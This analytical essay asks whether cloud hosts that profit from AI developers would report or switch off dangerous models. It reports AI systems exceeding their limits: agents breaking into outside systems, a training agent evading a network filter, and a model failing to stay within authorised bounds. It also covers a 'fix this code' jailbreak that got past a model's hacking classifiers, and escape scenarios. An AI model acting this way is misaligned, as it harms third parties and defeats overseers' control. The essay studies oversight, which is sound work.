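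Later announcements suggest that the first ones were incomplete. On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, along with rules for reporting such incidents, according to CzechCrunch. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident that month, after finding three in July. These additions do not prove concealment, since a company may reveal an old incident late because it has only just found it, but they are a reason not to treat any company's current total as final.

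The older cases have the opposite bias. The Board, ProPublica and the Journal wrote about Microsoft and Google because something had gone badly wrong, and investigators rarely write about flaws that a company fixed and announced on time. The cases show that large cloud companies sometimes put commercial or reputational worries ahead of candour, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

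They also concern companies reporting on themselves. A host that reports a customer's model would be exposing another company's failure, which might embarrass the host less but put more of its revenue at risk. Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model in June 2026 is the only known incident in which a host with a large stake in its customer was in that position.

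## What happened when Amazon raised the alarm about Anthropic's model?

On the night of Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon reportedly told the US government that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Amazon sold access to Fable through its cloud and was one of Anthropic's largest investors. By Friday night, under a government order, Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer worldwide, including Amazon's.

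Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers to keep people from using it for hacking. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given anyone abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

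### What happened, and how we know

The most reliable sources are two posts by Anthropic. It published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the order and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* confirms that the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers.

Who called whom is less certain. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest sequence of events but relies mostly on unnamed sources. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon has not confirmed this.

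| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's posts |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials, reportedly including Bessent, about the jailbreak | Press reports |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies also call officials | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
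| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic's statement |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations | Anthropic's later post |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic's later post |
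| 1 July | Fable returns on Anthropic's own platforms | Anthropic's later post |

The order was an export control, a rule that restricts who may receive a sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

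### How serious the jailbreak was

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and described the experiment in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers took open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable, Mythos and another Claude model, Opus, to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". They turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

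Anthropic says that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two accounts could describe the same code, since one way to test a repair is to see whether the attack still works. Defenders need such code every day, but an attacker could also use it on a system whose owner has not yet installed the repair.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour and not hacking help in general. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration.

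I find this persuasive about the examples in the report but less so about the technique. The published comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers had used, some of which were already public. If weaker models can solve an easy exercise, we can't use it to tell how much more Fable would do on a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos, but an outsider would want to see "fix this code" tried on large, unfamiliar programs before accepting that.

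Moussouris agreed with Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the government had misread the paper and that the government's response would harm defenders. Her experience advising the US government on export controls gives her review some credibility. But Anthropic had asked her to examine the report (Fortune, 2026), and she wrote, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. Other specialists could judge her conclusions only from her description.

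Dozens of security executives did support her general point. In a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, they called the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

The government may have known something that these experts did not. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It cited unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Records that could test the suspicion may well have existed, because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

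Anthropic addressed the flaw by training a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable now refuses harmless coding requests more often.

### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who still co-chaired his council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. Sacks had often clashed with Anthropic, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but unnamed officials gave Axios and Politico much the same account.

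The source at Anthropic said that the company received a 90-minute ultimatum with no details of the threat and no earlier warning of one. The source also said that Amodei's talks with the administration took place after officials had said they would impose the controls. The unnamed official said that hours of talks took place early on Friday, before the ultimatum. The two accounts are unlikely to both be right, and nobody has published the call records or messages that would settle the order of events.

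Accounts probably differ less on what Amodei said. According to Nolan, Politico reported that he argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. If he believed that, he might have seen nothing urgent to fix, and officials who saw the finding as a national security threat might have taken his answer as a refusal. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the flaw or pausing access instead of "dismissing" it as isolated. Anthropic surely could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, but it could have paused access, as it did that night once the law required it.

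### What Amazon told Anthropic, and what it did on its own cloud

Going to the Treasury was a reasonable next step if Amazon had first told Anthropic, as is usual practice, and Anthropic had dismissed the finding. If Amazon went to the government first, it denied its partner the chance to fix the flaw quietly.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) says "some reports suggest" it did, but doesn't name those reports. By Friday evening, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it has not said who provided the report or when. The complaint that Anthropic dismissed the finding implies that the company knew about it before the order, though it might have learned of it only that day.

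Later disclosures have not fully explained how Anthropic learned of the jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its 30 June post that it reviewed the report with Amazon over the following two weeks, but did not say when it first heard from Amazon. In the filing for its share sale in October, Anthropic warned that its conflict with the government could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That warning concerns a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude and does not explain who told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

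Amazon's conduct on its own cloud is only a little clearer. Its spokesperson pointed The Next Web to a status notice confirming that the shutdown had affected Amazon Web Services. On 30 June, Anthropic said it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. So Amazon's customers lost Fable in the general withdrawal, and no published account describes Amazon suspending the model earlier on Bedrock, its managed model service.

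If that account is complete, Amazon kept selling Fable for most of a day after warning officials that the model was dangerous. Amazon may have had good reasons. A day is a short time for a large company to withdraw a product, its contract with Anthropic may not have allowed it, and customers could still have bought Fable directly from Anthropic. Amazon may also have thought the matter less urgent than the government did.

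### Why an investor might have done it

Amazon has publicly given only a general explanation. It said that, as a large cloud provider with private and public customers, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", but it would not discuss particular cases.

That wording suggests that officials approached Amazon, and an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the new model. Sacks's phrase "came forward" suggests that Amazon took the initiative. Amazon would rather be seen as answering questions than as informing on its partners, while the administration's case is stronger if a worried investor approached it unprompted. Both accounts could be true, since an official may have asked for a general opinion of Fable and been told about a jailbreak.

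If the government did ask, the episode is weaker evidence that Amazon would volunteer bad news. Amazon could have declined to answer, but hiding a known flaw from officials who were already interested would have been a serious risk, and it would have looked worse when another company reported the same thing.

A sincere worry about security would explain the warning equally well. Amazon runs computers for banks and government agencies, so anyone who used Fable to attack them would be attacking Amazon's customers. If at least five other companies also called officials about the model, a grievance specific to Amazon is less likely to be the whole explanation. But Axios didn't name those companies, and some may have been Anthropic's competitors.

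Amazon's government business could have pushed it the same way, even without a request. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, when Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, citing concerns about domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the June order. Even so, a company that sells cloud services to the government had little to fear from officials for reporting a fault in Anthropic's model, and might have angered them if they learned it had kept one quiet. A cloud provider might be slower to report a developer that the government favoured.

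Some commentators thought rivalry was a better explanation. Roytburg quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who said that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases" because the two companies sell competing models. Dion Hinchcliffe of the research firm Futurum Group added that Amazon was falling behind in building the best models, so a setback for the leader did it little harm. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* points to Anthropic's deals with other compute providers. Less than a month after Amazon invested in April, Anthropic reportedly committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and agreed to rent machines from SpaceX. Amazon was also developing its own AI agents to find and fix security flaws.

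Amazon probably had little to gain from a false or exaggerated alarm, though such an alarm can benefit a rival. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so customers who lost Fable could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Those who wanted a rival product would more likely have tried OpenAI's than Amazon's Nova. Amazon also lost its commission on Fable and put its Anthropic shares at risk. Gizmodo itself doubted that Amazon expected to gain much from briefly blocking Anthropic. It suggested that Amazon was instead warning a disloyal partner, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to support that.

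I suspect Amazon acted mostly out of a mixture of security concern and deference to the government. We can't separate the two motives from the known facts, and a host with a strong interest in pleasing the government might behave exactly like one that cared only about safety.

### What Amazon could have expected to lose

The ban might have cost Amazon a lot of money. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that in a bad case Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion 90 days later. Once the government lifted the ban, that estimate rose to about $720 billion, and FutureSearch judged that lifting it had undone between half and three-quarters of the damage in bad cases. That implies total damage of roughly $125 billion to $185 billion, and a 14.7% owner's share would be $18 billion to $27 billion. FutureSearch's middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, so it did not consider such a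 loss the most likely outcome.

But Amazon could hardly have foreseen the order, because it had no precedent. A company that reports a jailbreak normally expects the developer to fix it within days or weeks while the product stays on sale. If that had happened, Amazon would have lost almost nothing by telling the government.

Staying silent was also unlikely to keep the flaw hidden. The technique was to ask a coding model to fix some code, which thousands of customers would do in their ordinary work. Somebody else was bound to notice soon, and perhaps already had. Because exposure was likely and the expected loss from speaking up was small, even a host that cared only about money would have reported the flaw, however large its stake. A host with a conflict of interest would face a harder choice if few others could find the flaw and reporting it would take the host's best-selling model off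 the market for months.

### How far the case reaches

Amazon's warning shows that a financial stake in a developer does not always keep a host from speaking up about that developer. This holds whatever Amazon's motive was.

The case does not show how a host would treat a misbehaving model, because Fable did nothing on its own initiative. The danger was that a person might misuse it. Amazon's researchers found the flaw by prompting the model, as any customer could have done, and did not need the records that a host holds. The case therefore does not show whether Amazon monitors what models do on its machines, or whether it would report a customer's agent that had broken into someone's network.

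Amazon didn't warn the public either. As far as anyone has reported, it spoke only to officials and possibly to Anthropic, and everyone else found out through leaks and Anthropic's statement. A bank using Fable on Amazon's cloud would have learned of the problem when the model stopped working.

The government forced Fable's withdrawal. Amazon did not switch the model off and, on the public evidence, did not ask anyone else to. If officials had not acted, Fable would presumably have stayed on sale at Amazon while Anthropic decided what to do about a flaw it considered minor.

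Before June, a host that found a jailbreak could expect a quiet repair. After what happened to Amazon, it has to allow for the chance that a single call to Washington will take a partner's best model away from the host's own customers for almost three weeks, over a flaw that many experts consider trivial. Anthropic has tried to make this less likely by drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If governments trust the scale, a host could report a minor flaw without fearing a ban. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hosts that earn money from Claude, and all the companies drafting the scale would benefit if it counted few jailbreaks as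 severe.

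## Would a host switch off a model it profits from?

The form of hosting determines who can switch a model off and what else stops with it. On a leased cluster, the developer controls the software, so it can stop one model and leave the rest running. The host controls the electricity, the network connection and the customer's account. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, every Claude model there would stop, along with any training or safety research in progress.

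Cutting the power would also erase the machines' working memory, and perhaps some evidence of what the model had been doing. A host could instead disconnect the cluster from the internet. That would preserve the evidence and stop an agent from attacking outsiders, though customers would still lose service from that building. Anthropic could move some customers to machines at Amazon or Google, and it could also restart the faulty model there.

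On a managed model service, the host can withdraw one model and keep selling the others. It may also be the only company that can withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI has no live connection to its models on Azure, so it would presumably have to ask Microsoft to withdraw one.

A host loses fairly little commission by withdrawing a model from such a service. In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that customers spent on Claude through them, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If the rate has not changed, the $14.6 billion of Claude sales through cloud companies in the first nine months of 2026 earned the hosts about $260 million a month between them. Some customers might also take their other business elsewhere, which could cost the host more than the commission.

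Google has full control over whether Gemini runs, but it has built Gemini into its search engine, phones and office software. Withdrawing the model would mean replacing it in each of these products, so Google would more likely go back to an earlier version.

Anthropic is now dividing the ability to switch off its models among more companies. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that partners operate for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The operator of such a data centre could turn off the power, but it would have no contract for the chips and would probably know little about what they were doing.

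### What the contracts allow

Cloud providers' standard terms give them wide powers to suspend customers. Amazon Web Services' customer agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party, could expose Amazon to liability, or could be unlawful. Running a model that was breaking into strangers' computers would seem to meet these conditions, and Amazon would not have to prove its case to anyone before acting. Google Cloud's terms generally give customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy, but allow immediate suspension if their activity could harm Google's network or other customers. Microsoft's standard terms limit a suspension to the smallest necessary part of the service and only for as long as needed.

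Customers that spend tens of billions of dollars negotiate their own contracts, so these clauses may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it does not use. TheZvi puts the sums at $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft.

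A host could be more willing to suspend a customer that has to pay whether or not it uses the service. Under Amazon's standard terms, a suspended customer still owes its fees. If Anthropic's contract works the same way, Amazon could switch off a cluster for a week and lose almost no rent. But if Amazon had no right to suspend service, it would be in breach, and Anthropic might try to get out of a $110 billion commitment. Amazon's lawyers would therefore want to know whether a model's misbehaviour counts as a breach by its developer, and whether the developer must get time to correct it first. A contract written to deal with late payments and stolen data may not cover either point.

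SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are easier to end. They run until 2029 and could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, but either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice after an initial period. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, so by Infobae's calculation the contracts could end in late April and late June that year at the earliest. The right to cancel may be valuable in a commercial dispute, but it would take too long to stop a model that was attacking a hospital.

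The public description of these terms has changed several times. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May prospectus, which let either party terminate on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. On 28 May, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. Reuters noted that the filing had not mentioned a six-month lease, in *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, published by The Telegraph India. A few days later, SpaceX amended its prospectus to add an initial three-month period, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

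### What Musk said about taking the machines back

When SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harm humanity. This is an unusually direct threat from a host to a frontier developer. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the formal announcement didn't mention this right and that the contract may not include it. Willison presumes that, if the contract does, Musk would decide what counts as harm, and he calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

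Events since then give a weak test of the threat. No report says that SpaceX took any capacity back after Anthropic disclosed the Claude break-ins in July, and by October the companies had enlarged the deal from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion. The break-ins did limited damage, and nobody has said that the models were running on SpaceX's machines, so Musk could reasonably have thought that the incidents fell far short of harming humanity. But a right to reclaim capacity that applies only to something much worse would not help with early warning signs.

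Musk has also given a purely commercial reason for ending the lease. He said in May that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce, and promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, and no one has reported a cancellation notice.

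SpaceX now has a strong financial reason to keep its tenant. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK. SpaceX would lose less if it could quickly rent the machines to someone else, and Musk said in May that it was already discussing large computing deals with other companies. A chip shortage makes replacement customers easier to find, so a host loses less money by cutting off a developer, whether for safety or for a better offer.

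Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute", according to Business Standard. Its concern is that a host will cut off its access too readily. A contract that protects the developer against that will usually also make the host slower to act in a real emergency.

### Whose models the safety frameworks cover

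Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all published frameworks for handling dangerous AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares twelve such frameworks. METR describes them as developers' plans for evaluating their own models and reducing the risks.

Amazon promises safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" reaches a dangerous level of ability. Read literally, this covers Nova but not Claude, even when Claude runs on Amazon's managed service. Microsoft's framework refers more generally to "a model", and Google's to "frontier AI models or systems". Microsoft could argue that selling an OpenAI model through Azure counts as deploying it, so its deployment rules should apply. But the quoted commitments from Microsoft and Google don't include a promise to test or withdraw a model they host for someone else.

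The three companies have made different promises even about their own models. METR lists all three as having conditions for halting deployment, but only Google and Microsoft as having conditions for halting development. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI division released a draft code about keeping humans in control in September 2026. The code is meant to guide Microsoft's model development from 2027, so it too mainly addresses Microsoft's role as a developer.

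A company can also withdraw such a promise. Anthropic appeared on both of METR's lists in December 2025. Two months later it rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

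### Customers that hosts have cut off

Hosts have cut off customers in which they held no stake. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the next day. Amazon cited 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline on 11 January and returned in mid-February with another host.

Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach and that Amazon wanted to protect Twitter, a larger customer. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the standard suspension clause in Amazon's contract probably allowed it to act at once, and that Parler had very little evidence that Amazon had plotted with Twitter.

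Amazon told the court that it had been sending Parler examples of violent posts since mid-November. It stopped hosting Parler about seven weeks later, after people had died and Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores or were about to. By then, the harm to Amazon's reputation from keeping Parler would have outweighed the value of the account.

Microsoft's case involved a more important customer. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in *‘A million calls an hour’* that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The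 ministry kept its other Microsoft services.

An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's data for either review, and he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. Microsoft took 50 days to act on the Guardian's reporting. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

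A developer with several hosts could move much faster than Parler did, because it would already have accounts and software in place elsewhere. In both cases, the host had little money at stake in the customer, and public outrage had made it harder to do nothing. The cases show that hosts can cut off a customer and will do so under pressure, but cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic would cost a host far more.

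### What hosts have done with models they profit from

No host is publicly known to have cut off another company's frontier model in which it held a stake. Fable 5 went offline because Anthropic, rather than a host, disabled it under a government order. Hosts have had few clear occasions to act, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that they would refuse.

The closest cases involve a host limiting its own product. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In long conversations it insulted and threatened users, and it told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft kept the chatbot running but, within about ten days of launch, limited each conversation to five exchanges, which suppressed most of the strange behaviour. It began to relax the limit a few days later. In February 2024, Google went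 further after Gemini produced historically absurd pictures of people. It stopped Gemini from making pictures of people for about six months but kept the rest of Gemini available.

Both companies acted quickly, but thousands of users could see the faults and the repair cost little. If a host found a hidden fault in its partner's best-selling model, users would not know about it and repairing it would cost more.

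Microsoft's testing of the Bing chatbot before that launch is more troubling. In late 2022, it tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the required approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed after publication that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

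Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's odd behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider release. He heard about these events from colleagues, and Microsoft confirmed that the approval was missing but not everything he said about the board's response. The test was small and the model was far less capable than those of 2026. Still, the host was the company in a hurry, because Microsoft wanted to use GPT-4 to win customers from Google. A plan that relies on the host to restrain a reckless developer needs to allow for the possibility that the host is the reckless one.

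### When developers stopped their own work

Developers have a larger stake in their models than any outside host, so when a developer stops, it shows that financial interest does not always decide the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and press reports from Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*) and Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success.

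| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and concern about the hacking ability of its next model, GPT-6 Astra | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; OpenAI held its largest planned run until 28 August | Not published; Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Apparently the break-ins by Claude models that it had disclosed in July | Outside hacking tests and the riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Not published; Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
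| OpenAI, September | On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Not published |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The public release planned for October | No new date reported | Sales of the new model; GPT-6 Astra remained its flagship |

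The trigger for the September pause is uncertain. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and OpenAI may have had both problems in mind.

None of the companies has published what its pause cost, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit for a company of its size. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae, so a two-week pause that left every machine idle would waste about $860 million. Anthropic paused only some kinds of training and could use the chips for other work, so its real cost was probably much lower. By comparison, taking every Claude model off sale for two weeks would have cost it about $3.1 billion in revenue at October's rate, and some customers would not have come back.

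The pauses were therefore real sacrifices, but they only delayed future products. Taking current ones off sale would have lost the companies more money. The companies also chose the scope of the pauses and decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI had further reasons to act in August, because it had just admitted that its agents had attacked another company and it expected questions from regulators.

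OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. The company had found the fault in its own tests, no outside victim is known, and its competitor Anthropic had released a new model the week before the news came out. Similarly, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta also owns large data centres, so in this case a compute provider held back a model it wholly owned.

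The pauses required no decision from the hosts, because OpenAI and Anthropic could stop a training run without a host's permission. No report describes a host asking for a pause or objecting to one.

### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that even dramatic evidence would persuade a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagines a company whose models already do most of its research and programming. The company then catches some of them trying to escape the data centre.

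Some staff want to shut the models down. Others reply that AI systems often do strange things, and that these models have completed huge numbers of tasks without trouble. The attempt might have come from a misunderstood instruction or from imitating a story in the training data. Competitors are close behind and may be running models with the same fault, so stopping alone could give them the lead without making anyone safer. The company could train the models not to repeat the behaviour and then carry on, but it would not know whether they had become safer or just harder to catch.

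This argument holds even if no one has bad intentions. When the evidence can be read in more than one way and stopping would be very costly, the people who want to continue will always have something reasonable to say.

The events of 2026 partly match what Shlegeris expected. OpenAI's agents escaped, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. A new, more capable model was reaching customers less than eight weeks after the break-in. No public account describes OpenAI withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, or Anthropic withdrawing Opus 4.7 after it kept attacking a system it had identified as real. The companies' explanations also resembled those he expected, since Anthropic blamed operations more than alignment and Google defended Gemini's conduct.

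So far, Shlegeris has been too pessimistic about companies slowing down. OpenAI stopped training twice within about two months and gave up a planned release because a model did not stay within its limits. Shlegeris could answer that his scenario concerns a later stage, when a company depends on its models for nearly all its work and a pause would stop almost everything. Companies are moving toward that stage. In TheZvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of its business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. TheZvi also concludes that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does.

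Whether a replacement is ready may matter as much as the strength of the evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI could restore the previous version almost at once, so customers barely noticed an interruption. If a fault affected every recent version, the company would have nothing comparable to offer, and its staff would find Shlegeris's objections much more persuasive.

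A host would usually be less able to judge such a dispute than the developer's own staff, because it sees less of the evidence. Yet it would need to switch off a model mainly when those staff, or their managers, had looked at the evidence and decided to continue. The developer chose to stop in each of the 2026 pauses, so no host had to overrule a developer.

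## What would make an interested provider's word believable?

A host that promises to overrule a developer therefore has no record of doing so. Outsiders must trust the promise or find a way to check it. Governments have long had the same problem with private inspectors paid by the companies they inspect, and in one case economists ran an experiment to test a remedy.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

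Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures their emissions. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no audit firm could stay with a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the reports were unreliable despite these safeguards. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit at a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

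With the regulator's help, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

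Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust from their boilers, but the engineers' own readings were above the limit 59% of the time. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings, and the reform cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the reform applied, so the result can't come from honest firms joining the reformed group.

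Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions vary between factories. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, re-inspection does little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business. The reform also didn't end false reporting.

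In the invented example used earlier, a host that owns 14.7% of a developer reports a fault only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 20%. If nobody else was likely to find the fault, re-inspecting 20% of cases, the Gujarat rate, would be just enough to make the host report it, provided that every check of a hidden fault uncovered it. If inspectors missed half of the hidden faults, they would have to check 40% of cases.

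### Where hosts differ from factory auditors

The Gujarat reform, in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, is better suited to choosing auditors who inspect hosts than to choosing the hosts themselves. A regulator can't assign data centres to developers at random, because a developer needs particular chips in huge numbers.

Pollution measurements are also easier to repeat than measurements of model misbehavior. Two teams can sample the same chimney a week apart and expect similar readings, but a model may misbehave in only ten of a million sessions. A second team checking sessions at random would have to read about 200,000 transcripts to find two of those ten.

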